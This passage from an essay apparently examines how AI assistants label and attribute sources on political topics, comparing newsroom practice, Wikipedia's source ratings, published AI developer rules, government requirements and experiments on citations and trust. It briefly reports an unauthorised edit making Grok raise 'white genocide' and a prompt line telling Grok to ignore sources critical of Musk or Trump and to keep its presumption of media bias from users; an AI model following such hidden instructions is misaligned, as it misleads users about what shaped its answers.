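The disagreement over describing a source's outlook is harder to reconcile. Wikipedia's guideline on biased sources allows such descriptions. It suggests phrases such as "the feminist Betty Friedan" and "the Marxist economist Harry Magdoff", and also gives the example of Barry Goldwater, a conservative Republican. These are easy cases because all three accepted the description, and Goldwater used "conservative" in a book title. When people dispute a description, editors often prefer a name and a link, because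 the linked article can explain the dispute, whereas editors would have to defend an adjective in every article that used it. An adjective before a claim can also encourage readers to dismiss the claim before reading it.

Journalists reply that most people won't look anything up. When Shepard was writing her column, a college intern asked her what the Brookings Institution was. The Journalist's Resource, which publishes research-based advice for reporters, calls it a disservice to quote a think tank without giving its leaning or motivation. Assistants seem closer to radio than to Wikipedia here, because most people who get news from chatbots don't regularly open the sources.

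### Hard cases

Conservatives have long complained that reporters label right-wing groups "conservative" but let liberal ones pass as neutral experts. Shepard's staff tallied how four NPR programmes described six think tanks from January to October 2010.

| Think tank | Mentions | Mentions with a political label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cato Institute | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Center for American Progress | 29 | 11 | 38% |
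| Heritage Foundation | 21 | 8 | 38% |
| American Enterprise Institute | 35 | 8 | 23% |
| Brookings Institution | 101 | 0 | 0% |
| Peterson Institute | 13 | 0 | 0% |

NPR labelled Heritage and the Center for American Progress, the two groups with the clearest declared politics, in the same share of mentions. Whether the complaint holds depends almost entirely on how Brookings is classified. Shepard wrote that its staff span the ideological spectrum, though many conservatives regard it as centre-left. If Brookings counts as liberal, NPR labelled the liberal groups in 8% of mentions and the two conservative ones, Heritage and the American Enterprise Institute, in 29%. So a count of labels can't settle the argument about bias, because the person counting must first decide which groups need a label.

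The count does show that NPR mostly left its listeners without any label. Even among the four groups with a recognisable outlook, 63% of mentions had none. The 2017 analysis, which covered six months of NPR's main news programmes, found that roughly 40% of think-tank mentions lacked sufficient identification. That may be an improvement, but the second test was looser, since it asked whether a listener could reasonably work out the expert's bias. Online stories did much better than radio, which suggests that airtime was part of the problem. (The column has its own slip: it praises a story for introducing Frank Gaffney properly and then calls his Center for Security Policy the "Center for Policy Studies".)

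When two groups appear side by side, a writer can use the same kind of description for both. "The conservative Heritage Foundation and the progressive Center for American Progress" is fair, and both groups would accept it. This works less well when only one side declares its politics, but facts can then replace the adjective. Shepard praised an NPR reporter who introduced Joe Minarik as a former Clinton administration official now at the Committee for Economic Development, "which seeks to present a centrist point of view". Listeners learned where Minarik had worked and how the group describes itself, and NPR did not have to decide whether the group was centrist.

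The Peterson Institute for International Economics objected to Shepard's column, although she had not given the institute a political label. She had written that Peter G. Peterson, a former Wall Street investor, partly funded the institute, and had listed it with Cato and the Center for American Progress. The institute replied that it had no ideology and that Peterson was one of many funders. It also cited a 2005 study by the economists Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo, who scored think tanks from most conservative to most liberal, on a scale that ran up to 100, based on which members of Congress cited them. The institute scored 48.8, almost exactly in the middle.

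Outside evidence is a better reply than "we are nonpartisan", which anyone can say. But the institute's evidence was weaker than it looked, because the American Civil Liberties Union scored 49.8 in the same study, and few people would call it centrist. The institute's point about money was stronger, because naming one donor out of many can mislead readers even if the donation is real. A funding label should therefore keep the donation in proportion.

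News organisations also object when such labels are applied to them. In April 2023 Twitter labelled NPR's account "US state-affiliated media", a term it had used for outlets like RT, and later changed this to "government-funded". NPR said that federal grants made up less than 1% of its budget, and stopped posting there. Both labels had some basis in fact, but they implied that the government controlled NPR's journalism, and Twitter had no evidence of that. A source's objection is a good reason to check a label, and sometimes to report the objection, but it shouldn't be enough to get the label removed, because RT could then have its label removed too.

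**One advocacy group calls another a hate group.** The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights organisation that tracks extremism, put the Family Research Council on its list of hate groups in 2010. The council, a Christian conservative group that opposes gay rights, rejects the designation. The SPLC said it listed such groups for spreading falsehoods about gay people, not merely for opposing same-sex marriage. An editor following Wikipedia's guideline would write something like "The SPLC lists the council as a hate group", which attributes the label to the SPLC.

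This is better than stating the label as fact, but a reader may not realise that the SPLC is itself an advocacy organisation. It can also be wrong. In 2018 it apologised to Maajid Nawaz, a British campaigner against extremism, for listing him among anti-Muslim extremists, and paid a settlement of $3.375 million. An assistant answering a question about gay rights should probably report the designation, the grounds for it and the council's denial. If the question is about child tax credits, "a Christian conservative advocacy group" is enough, and adding the SPLC's verdict would mostly discredit the council's figures by association.

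The label "Hamas-run health ministry" is accurate, because Hamas took control of Gaza in 2007 and the ministry that counts the dead there has been part of its government since. Hamas also had an obvious interest in the numbers. But the label doesn't explain how the ministry counts. The ministry's total for the 2014 war was 2,310, close to the United Nations' 2,251 and Israel's 2,125. After the explosion at al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, however, it reported 471 deaths, while US intelligence estimated 100 to 300.

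Calling the Gaza Health Ministry "Hamas-run" with no further description encourages readers to dismiss its death toll, but omitting the label hides an interest they would want to know about. The Associated Press has often used about 20 more words to add that medical professionals staff the ministry and that its count doesn't separate civilians from fighters. Those details are worth the extra length. The lack of a separate count for fighters may matter more to readers than the ministry's politics, because it affects what the number means even if the count is perfect.

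**The source won't reveal its donors.** American charities do not have to publish their donors' names, and many policy groups don't. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Writing about think tanks and using their research* warns reporters not to be less careful with a think tank because it is a nonprofit, and points out that the National Football League was a nonprofit until 2015. When a group keeps its donors secret, "which does not disclose its donors" is a fair description that any reader can check. "Reportedly industry-funded" is fair only if someone has reported it and the writer says who.

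A group can have honest reasons for keeping its supporters secret. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists, because members had faced reprisals. Groups on the left and the right rely on the same argument today, so a writer who mentions one group's secret donors should do the same for any other group in the answer that has them. If an assistant looks for a list of Larkfield's donors and finds none, it can say that a quick search found no list, but it can't conclude that Larkfield does not disclose its donors.

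### The dispute over Wikipedia's list of rated sources

Wikipedia's volunteer editors kept having the same arguments about the same publications, so they began recording the results in a list called "Perennial sources". The main ratings are "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Editors should normally not cite a deprecated source at all. An early and famous example is the *Daily Mail*, which was deprecated in 2017. Each entry links to the discussions behind its rating.

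Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and left in 2002, says its list of source ratings keeps conservative views out. In autumn 2025 he published nine proposals for reform, including one to abolish "source blacklists". Critics had many examples to cite. At that time, the list rated CNN and MSNBC as generally reliable but Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science. In *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC*, Olohan (2025) calls the list an effective blacklist of right-leaning outlets and accuses Wales of playing this down while admitting that Wikipedia relies on legacy media. Olohan writes for the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press. The center has a direct stake in the argument because Wikipedia's editors have rated its sites generally unreliable.

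Defenders of the list answer that it rates accuracy, not politics. It rates *The Wall Street Journal* as generally reliable and deprecates the left-wing sites Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone. Defenders also say that "blacklist" is the wrong word, because editors can still cite most low-rated outlets for the outlets' own opinions, and that anyone can reopen a rating by bringing new evidence to a public discussion.

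This is a decent defence of individual ratings, but it doesn't show that the system as a whole is even-handed. Volunteers who turn up to argue decide the outcome, and nobody ensures that they resemble the public. Some evidence supports the critics. Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza examined the news sources in a dataset of about 30 million Wikipedia citations and found a moderate liberal tilt, which remained after they controlled for the outlets' reliability. This counts against the claim that reliability explains the whole tilt, although the reliability scores came from a rating site that has itself been criticised. The study measured which sources editors cite, so it can't show that the list caused the tilt.

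The dispute has since become more political. The Republican-led House Oversight Committee opened an investigation into alleged bias and manipulation on Wikipedia, and in October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a rival encyclopedia written by AI. In June 2026 Wikipedia blocked Sanger from editing after his campaign for reform, according to KFBK News Radio's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026). The block complicates the defenders' argument that anyone can challenge a rating, though it doesn't show whether the ratings are fair.

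This dispute has some effect on assistants whenever they rely on Wikipedia. It would affect them more if a developer used the list as a filter, and the filter would probably be cruder than Wikipedia's own use of the list. Wikipedia's editors can decide that a generally unreliable outlet is the right source for what its own columnists think, but a filter would remove the outlet's pages before the assistant read them.

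### What doesn't carry over to assistants

Newsroom rules depend on people having someone to complain to. Listeners wrote to NPR about Stephen Moore, the ombudsman's office checked six months of broadcasts, and Memmott, as standards editor, agreed in writing that NPR had to be more consistent. The Peterson Institute asked for a clarification, and NPR attached it to the column, where it remains. The companies behind AI assistants also accept complaints, but no named editor approved the sentence a user saw.

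The draft of SPJ's revised ethics code dealt with AI by keeping reporters "ethically responsible for their work, regardless of the tools and technology used", as quoted in CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026). This makes sense for a reporter who uses a chatbot to draft a story, because the reporter can read the draft before publishing it. But when a user asks an assistant about the minimum wage, the user is the first person to read the answer.

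Wikipedia has no named editor for each article either, but its public record makes up for that. Anyone can see who added "conservative" to an article, when, and what other editors said about it on the talk page, where they discuss changes. The process is slow and often bad-tempered, and people can lose access to it, as Sanger's case shows, but a complaint can lead to a correction that every later reader sees.

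An assistant writes each answer anew, so there is often no equivalent text to correct. Suppose it tells one user that Larkfield is "an industry-funded group", tells another that it is "a nonpartisan institute" and gives a third no description. Larkfield and its opponents may never learn of these answers, and each could look reasonable to the person reading it. Uneven labels are hard to detect for the same reason. Shepard's staff could find NPR's by reviewing public broadcasts, but an assistant's answers are mostly in private conversations.

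Unlike someone listening to a four-minute radio report, an assistant's user can ask who funds the Larkfield Institute and get an answer. But the user has to suspect that there is something to ask about, and the institute's name gives them no reason to.

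## What do AI developers and governments ask of assistants?

Several AI developers publish statements of how their models should behave, which are the closest equivalent to a newsroom's rulebook. Some also publish the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Governments have recently added their own requirements. Most of these texts concern the assistant's opinions and contain much less about its sources. An assistant could follow nearly all of them and still repeat the fictional Larkfield Institute's job-loss estimate without mentioning that restaurant chains fund the institute.

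### OpenAI's rule on objectivity

OpenAI's Model Spec has had a section headed "Assume an objective point of view" since February 2025. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to describe significant views fairly, "particularly those supported by reliable sources", and to provide citations when appropriate. The assistant should present the strongest arguments for each position and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should usually give context without taking a stance. It should avoid false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists, so it should simply say yes if asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

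Much of this resembles Wikipedia's approach, but the section doesn't define "reliable," and Wikipedia's editors have spent years arguing over which publications qualify. An assistant might count Larkfield's report as reliable because economists wrote it, or as unreliable because of who paid them. "Acceptance" is also vague, because the public and the experts can disagree. Rent control, for example, is much more popular with voters than with economists.

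The section is more specific about loaded language. On controversial topics, the assistant should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting someone or citing a specific source. So it shouldn't call a higher minimum wage "reckless" itself, but it could report that Larkfield does. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover the claim that a rise "would cost 400,000 jobs", which contains no subjective term. Claims of this kind most need to be attributed to a source.

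OpenAI's model answer to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" doesn't show how to use sources either. It has three sentences for higher taxes, three against and one about weighing the two, but the only people it mentions are "some proponents" and "opponents". A model trained on this example would learn to balance arguments but not to attribute them. The answer also states in the assistant's own voice that higher taxes can raise significant revenue and may drive wealthy people to move their money abroad. Both statements are reasonable, but much of the dispute is about the size of each effect, and the answer gives no estimates or links.

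The objectivity rule is also only a default. OpenAI lets developers who build products on its models replace it, and gives the example of a developer who instructs the model to oppose affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the person using such a product may not know about the instruction. An employers' lobby could presumably build a "wage adviser" in the same way, although OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some kinds of deception. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where the assistant must not let third-party customisation introduce biases or omissions that could undermine a user's ability to form an informed opinion. That protects users from a partisan developer, but it doesn't address partisan pages that the assistant finds in a search.

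### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new edition has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults and dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

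This is a smaller change than it may appear. Under the 2025 edition, a user could already override the objectivity rule only explicitly, whereas hints from context could override the weaker "guidelines". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The press summaries of the rewrite mention perspectives and opinions but no new rule on choosing or describing sources.

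The rule against guessing matters more now because the new edition also has a section on using past conversations and memories. Suppose ChatGPT remembers a user's complaints about union dues. It could guess from this that the user is a small employer and explain how a wage rise would affect payroll, which might help. It could also search mainly for studies of job losses, and the user would probably never notice.

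OpenAI wants the model's assumptions to be visible and easy to change, so that personalisation doesn't quietly steer people's choices, according to Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026). Mowshowitz summarises the same guidance as telling the model to include information about the user silently or naturally when it can. These aims conflict, and making the assumptions visible seems much safer on contested questions. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that memory moved ChatGPT's answers slightly towards the user's own party, but this finding doesn't test the new guidance, which OpenAI published only days before the election. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

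Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The older example about tall people and sports has the same weakness. A more useful example would give the model two conflicting job estimates, one from a union and one from a trade association, and show how to handle them well.

### Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta

Anthropic relies less on rules than OpenAI does. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mostly explains what good character and judgement would involve. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's rewrite has widened the contrast between the two companies. On politics, Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people with very different beliefs. Claude should offer balanced information on questions where informed people disagree, keep its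 own opinions on heated issues to itself by default, and use neutral rather than loaded words. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people won't like it.

Anthropic also says Claude should be able to make the case for a position in terms that the people who hold it would recognise and endorse. This test of fairness works well for arguments. If restaurant owners think Claude's summary of their objections to a $17 minimum wage misses the point, Claude has probably summarised them badly.

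The test works less well for descriptions of a source, because a source's approval isn't good evidence that a description is complete. Larkfield would accept "an independent research institute", and a union might prefer "a restaurant industry front". "A policy group that restaurant chains fund" is accurate and fairly neutral, but Larkfield might still object to it.

The constitution says Claude should be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites, and should treat instructions in documents or search results as information, not commands. It also says Claude's confidence should follow the evidence even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies, which helps when a government has a stake in the answer. But a policy group like Larkfield, with good economists and a well-designed site, isn't an "unreliable website" in the ordinary sense, so none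 of this guidance clearly applies to it.

xAI, the company behind Grok, has given the most direct instructions about sources. It began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In July 2025 the prompt for Grok's replies on X told it to look for diverse sources "representing all parties" when a question involved current events, subjective claims or statistics. Grok was also to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and the prompt added that it had no need to repeat this to the user. The instructions for Grok 4, which xAI released that month, kept the search for all parties and the assumption about the media.

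Searching for sources from every party is a good idea because it might counteract the tendency of slanted questions to bring back slanted pages, and few other published rules cover searching. The assumption that newspapers' viewpoints are biased is harder to defend. There is no similar warning about think tanks, companies, governments or popular accounts on X, so Grok would have more reason to discount a newspaper columnist than Larkfield. Keeping the assumption from users makes this worse, because they can't tell that Grok has discounted anything.

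xAI's record also shows how easily a company can misuse a rule about sources. In February 2025 users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore all sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Musk owns xAI and was then working for Trump's administration. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company removed it. People discovered the instruction because Grok would reveal its prompt when asked. A similar filter inside a search system, which chooses pages before the model sees them, would be much harder to find.

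Google and Meta have published less on this subject. Under Google's guidelines, the Gemini app should give several points of view on politically divisive topics unless the user asks for a particular one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. Both companies' statements concern viewpoints, and an assistant could satisfy either without naming anyone who holds them.

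### What governments require

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies only to the language models that federal agencies buy, but a developer that sells the same model to the public may well train it to suit the government. The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means a model should be a nonpartisan tool, and developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

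The uncertainty requirement is useful for sourcing. An assistant that changes Larkfield's "could cost up to 400,000 jobs" into "would cost 400,000 jobs" arguably violates it. But the order doesn't require the assistant to say where the number came from.

Critics say the order is itself partisan. Its neutrality principle names only one dogma, diversity, equity and inclusion, which the administration opposes, and gives no example from the right. Supporters can reply that the rule covers partisan judgements of any kind and that the order responds to real failures, such as Google's image generator changing the race of historical figures in 2024. Both points are fair, but an administration with strong views on these subjects also decides which models comply, which gives vendors a reason to worry more about offending the administration's side than the other.

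In December 2025, the White House budget office issued follow-up guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and to update their buying procedures by March 2026. The guidance mainly calls for vendors to provide an acceptable-use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also request other information, including details about system prompts and the results of bias tests. This is a cautious way to enforce a vague standard, since officials don't have to decide whether each answer is neutral. Asking about system prompts could also reveal instructions like the one that shielded Musk and Trump, if vendors disclose them.

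The European Union has no general rule that an assistant must be politically neutral. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, including the web domains that supplied the most text. The summary may show whether the training data included a lot of state media, but not which pages an assistant reads before answering a question.

The European Commission's 2024 election guidelines for very large online platforms and search engines, issued under the Digital Services Act, come closer to a sourcing rule. They recommend that AI-generated election information be based on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, and that AI systems not misrepresent the sources they quote or cite. The guidelines aren't binding, and they work best for questions with an official answer, such as when the polls close.

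### The dispute over NewsGuard

A developer that wants its assistant to prefer reliable sources can judge sites itself or buy ratings from a company such as NewsGuard. Buying ratings has become politically risky in the United States. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, soon to be chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to the heads of Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft to ask about their dealings with NewsGuard. He called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel" and reminded the four firms that the law protects them when they moderate content in good faith.

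In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded documents from NewsGuard as part of an inquiry into whether advertisers had colluded to boycott certain media. Later that year it set conditions on a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic. The final conditions restrict the merged company's use of ratings that reflect views on an outlet's accuracy or journalistic standards. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster that NewsGuard rates poorly, had asked for changes because an earlier draft would not have covered NewsGuard.

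NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its opinions in violation of the First Amendment. The FTC's stated concern is valid in principle, since competing advertisers who agree to withhold money from an outlet may be breaking competition law. But that concern doesn't explain very well why one company shouldn't be free to buy a rating and act on it. NewsGuard has revenue at stake as well as a principle, and conservatives' complaints about its ratings could be right even if the FTC has acted unlawfully.

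The case is about advertising, but AI developers are likely to notice it. A company that uses outside ratings to rank sources may attract an investigation, while one that uses its own unpublished ranking probably won't, because nobody outside the company can see the ranking. Such pressure could leave the public knowing less about how assistants choose sources without making the choices any fairer.

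### Does "objective" mean anything?

Some critics think these rules depend on an undefined term. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* argues that OpenAI is naive or disingenuous to imply that it can separate "important context" from controversy. The minimum wage debate supports this objection, because the two sides disagree about whether an answer should mention restaurant chains' profits, the price of a meal or the rent on a small flat. An assistant that selects the context therefore influences the answer.

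OpenAI's tests of political bias, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, look for problems such as opinions that the model presents as its own and coverage that leaves out legitimate viewpoints. In a related complaint, the article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* points out that none of the tests' categories measures whether an answer is accurate. An assistant could do well on these tests while presenting two false job estimates in an even tone.

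OpenAI answers that its principle draws on scientific objectivity and deliberative discourse, and that its core idea is to represent significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance. It accepts that staying neutral on subjects some people consider morally wrong may be controversial, but says that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also says that OpenAI wants AI that more people can understand and help shape, and the company has asked the public where they disagree with the new edition.

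This is a reasonable defence of withholding opinions, but it is less convincing about choosing sources. A system that picks a handful of pages out of thousands can't literally do so "without imposing an editorial stance". Anthropic's comparison with judges and civil servants is more modest, since people in those jobs use judgement all the time and are held to standards of fairness.

### How the rules compare

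The table covers what each text asks of an assistant on political or contested subjects. "Empty" means that the text has no specific rule.

| Text | Attribution | Labels | Balance | Choice of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) | Citations when appropriate; subjective terms only in quotations or with a source | Empty | In proportion to acceptance and evidence | "Reliable sources", without a definition |
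| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | Empty | Empty | Balanced where informed people disagree, plain where the evidence is clear | Scepticism towards unreliable websites |
| xAI's Grok prompt (July 2025) | Empty | No need to tell users that it presumes media bias | All parties represented | Diverse sources; media viewpoints presumed biased |
| Google's Gemini guidelines | Empty | Empty | Several views unless the user asks for one | Empty |
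| Meta's Llama 4 announcement | Empty | Empty | Both sides | Empty |
| US executive order (July 2025) | Empty | Empty | Neutral and nonpartisan | Empty |
| EU election guidelines (2024) | Accurate quotations and references | Empty | Empty | Reliable sources, such as electoral authorities |

Six of the seven cells for labels are empty, and the other describes what the assistant can leave unsaid. None of these texts specifically asks an assistant to tell users who funds a source or what it campaigns for. In 2016, NPR's standards editor told reporters to seek that information.

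General rules about honesty might fill part of the gap. OpenAI tells the assistant not to mislead people by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding of the truth, and Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want. Both rules seem to cover the restaurant funding behind Larkfield's estimate. But an assistant can only withhold or volunteer what it knows, and neither rule clearly requires it to find out who paid for a report before using it.

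## Do citations and source labels change what readers believe?

Telling readers who funds a source achieves little if they ignore it, and could leave them worse informed if they treat it as an excuse to dismiss good evidence. Researchers have run experiments on whether citations make people trust an answer more, whether AI summaries change people's views on an issue, and whether people believe a claim less once they know who made it. The experiments on citations and summaries mostly used AI answers. Most of those that identified who made a claim used news headlines, political advertising or research summaries, so their results may not carry over to assistants.

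### Citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Trust averaged 7.73 in the group whose answers had no citations, 8.10 in the group with one and 8.17 in the group with five. The first citation raised trust by about 0.15 of a standard deviation, and the next four barely raised it further.

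Some participants got citations that the team picked at random from other people's questions. The paper concludes that even these citations raised trust, but the evidence is weak. It estimates that trust was only 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

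Relevant citations scored 0.27 points higher than random ones, which is hard to explain. Each citation was a number in brackets, and its web address appeared only when someone moved the mouse over it. People did this for less than 10% of the answers. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether the citation was relevant.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, used a larger sample and more political questions. They showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and whether taxing the wealthy more would raise revenue. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. That was still about twice the difference in trust between the AI answers and the same text presented as an ordinary search result.

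The effect was clear for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI. It was not significant for gun control, immigration, taxes, health care, vaccines or climate change. Only 785 participants saw references, so the experiment could easily have missed small effects on single topics. People with settled opinions on guns may also care less about links.

Li and Aral also put a broken or irrelevant link into some answers. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. Participants spent the most time on their first answer, but even there a bad link didn't reduce their trust in the answer. But the researchers replaced only one reference in each of these answers, so the result doesn't show how people would react if most of the links were bad.

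Votes from real users show a similar pattern. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected the 12,652 votes from which Yang drew, and found that people tended to prefer whichever of two answers had more citations. For about 800 conversations, the team had an AI model check whether each cited page supported the sentence that cited it. Supporting citations were associated with more wins, with a coefficient of 0.285 in the team's statistical model, where zero would mean no association. The coefficient for irrelevant citations was almost as high, at 0.273.

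This is only a correlation, and answers with many links of either kind may also be more detailed. It is still worrying, because a developer that trained an assistant on such votes might teach it to add links whether or not they support its claims.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested source labels and confidence ratings on 5,151 people who read answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Several of the authors did the work at Meta, which has a commercial interest in how much people trust its assistant. Both features had a small effect on what people thought of the answers, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Readers of an answer about the minimum wage won't be told afterwards whether it was right, so their first impression probably lasts longer.

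None of these experiments compared citations to advocacy organisations with citations to neutral sources. But if readers hardly react to a broken link, they are unlikely to react much to the fictional Larkfield Institute's web address.

### Few readers follow the links

In March 2025, 900 US adults let the Pew Research Center record their browsing. Pew's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports that they clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of their visits to search pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, and on 15% of visits to search pages without a summary.

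Google, which faces complaints from publishers about lost traffic, said that Pew had used a flawed method and an unrepresentative set of searches, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The objection has some force against the comparison between 8% and 15%, because searches phrased as questions bring up summaries more often, and someone with a simple question may not need to click on anything. It matters much less for the 1% figure. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary and had to rerun the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so the true figure could be somewhat higher. But it would have to be many times higher to show that readers usually check the sources.

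Checking may not help much either. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, studied 20 people who used Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy but didn't make participants feel a need to check them. When they did check, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used. Someone who checks Larkfield's figure in Larkfield's own report can confirm that the figure appears there, but not whether it is accurate.

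### AI summaries and opinions

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI summary can change what people think about an issue. They showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four that were neutral. Most people also saw a 100-word AI summary of those results that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

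The table shows how much each summary changed people's views, compared with those who saw no summary. The changes are in points on six-point scales, and a plus sign means a more favourable view.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Views on policy | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.34 |

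The shifts in attitude were about a quarter of a standard deviation, much larger than the effect of references on trust. Every fact in the summaries also appeared in the results below them, so attitudes shifted because of which facts the summaries included. An assistant that reads ten pages on the minimum wage and reports only the job losses could have the same effect, even if every sentence is true and cited.

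Only the summaries of harms clearly changed views on policy. The difference between their effect and that of the summaries of benefits was not significant, so the results don't show that summaries of harms are more persuasive. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but its position made no clear difference to intentions or policy views. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the issue.

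The experiment has limits. Participants answered within minutes of seeing the page, and they couldn't click the links, which were fictitious. Few people choose a party based on its position on artificial sweeteners, so opinions about them may be easier to change than opinions about immigration. The experiment also didn't include a balanced summary, which most developers say they want.

The wording of an answer matters too. For Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 people rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI response and then rated them again. The team measured

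belief shift = a × (second rating − first rating)

where a is +1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it, so a positive number means that the person moved towards the AI. For the opinions, which came from a Reddit debating forum, the share of ratings on the AI's side rose from 50% to 65%.

Detailed responses shifted beliefs by 3.7 points more than brief ones. The detailed ones had more citations, facts and statistics, and even the brief ones had a citation, so the experiment can't show which of these persuaded people. The results for tone are clearer. Responses full of doubt moved people by 10.6 points on average, neutral ones by 15.6 and emphatic ones by 13.2.

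The loss of hedges that Belem and colleagues found is therefore more worrying, because an estimate that loses its "could" probably becomes more persuasive as well as less accurate. The hedges in the experiment were stronger, such as "I'm not sure", so losing a single "could" may matter less.

### Source names

Source labels can strongly affect how credible research seems to readers who know the field. In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2017), Carey Doberstein gave Canadian provincial officials short summaries of policy research and switched the affiliations on some of them. Officials found research substantially more credible when it was attributed to academics than to a think tank or advocacy group, regardless of the content.

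This is discouraging, because such officials read research as part of their job. Trusting universities more than lobby groups may be a good rule of thumb, but anyone who relies on it this heavily will accept a weak university study and reject a careful one from a think tank.

Source names seem to influence ordinary news readers much less. Nicholas Dias, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand ran survey experiments with nearly 7,000 Americans for *Emphasizing Publishers Does Not Effectively Reduce Susceptibility to Misinformation on Social Media* (2020). Making a headline's publisher more visible, for example with a logo, did little to help people tell true headlines from false ones. They argue that a publisher's name changes readers' judgment only when it conflicts with how plausible the headline seems. People already doubt a far-fetched story, so learning that it comes from a dubious site changes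 little. They also warn that drawing attention to publishers could backfire, because distrusted outlets also publish true stories.

An estimate of job losses is harder to judge from its content alone than a far-fetched headline. Few readers can tell whether 400,000 lost jobs is too high, so information about who produced the estimate is more useful to them, though a name helps only if they recognise it.

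*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), by Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler, found that political attack ads from unknown groups worked better on average than ads from candidates. Telling people about the group's donors removed the advantage. Larkfield is in much the same position as those groups, so an assistant that gives only its name may lend it more credibility than the National Restaurant Association would get for the same number.

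### Labels for politics, reliability and funding

Labels showing a source's political slant have had mixed results. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines. Some saw labels from Ground News, which classifies the political slant of news. Others saw the same labels reversed, ChatGPT's verdict on accuracy, or no label.

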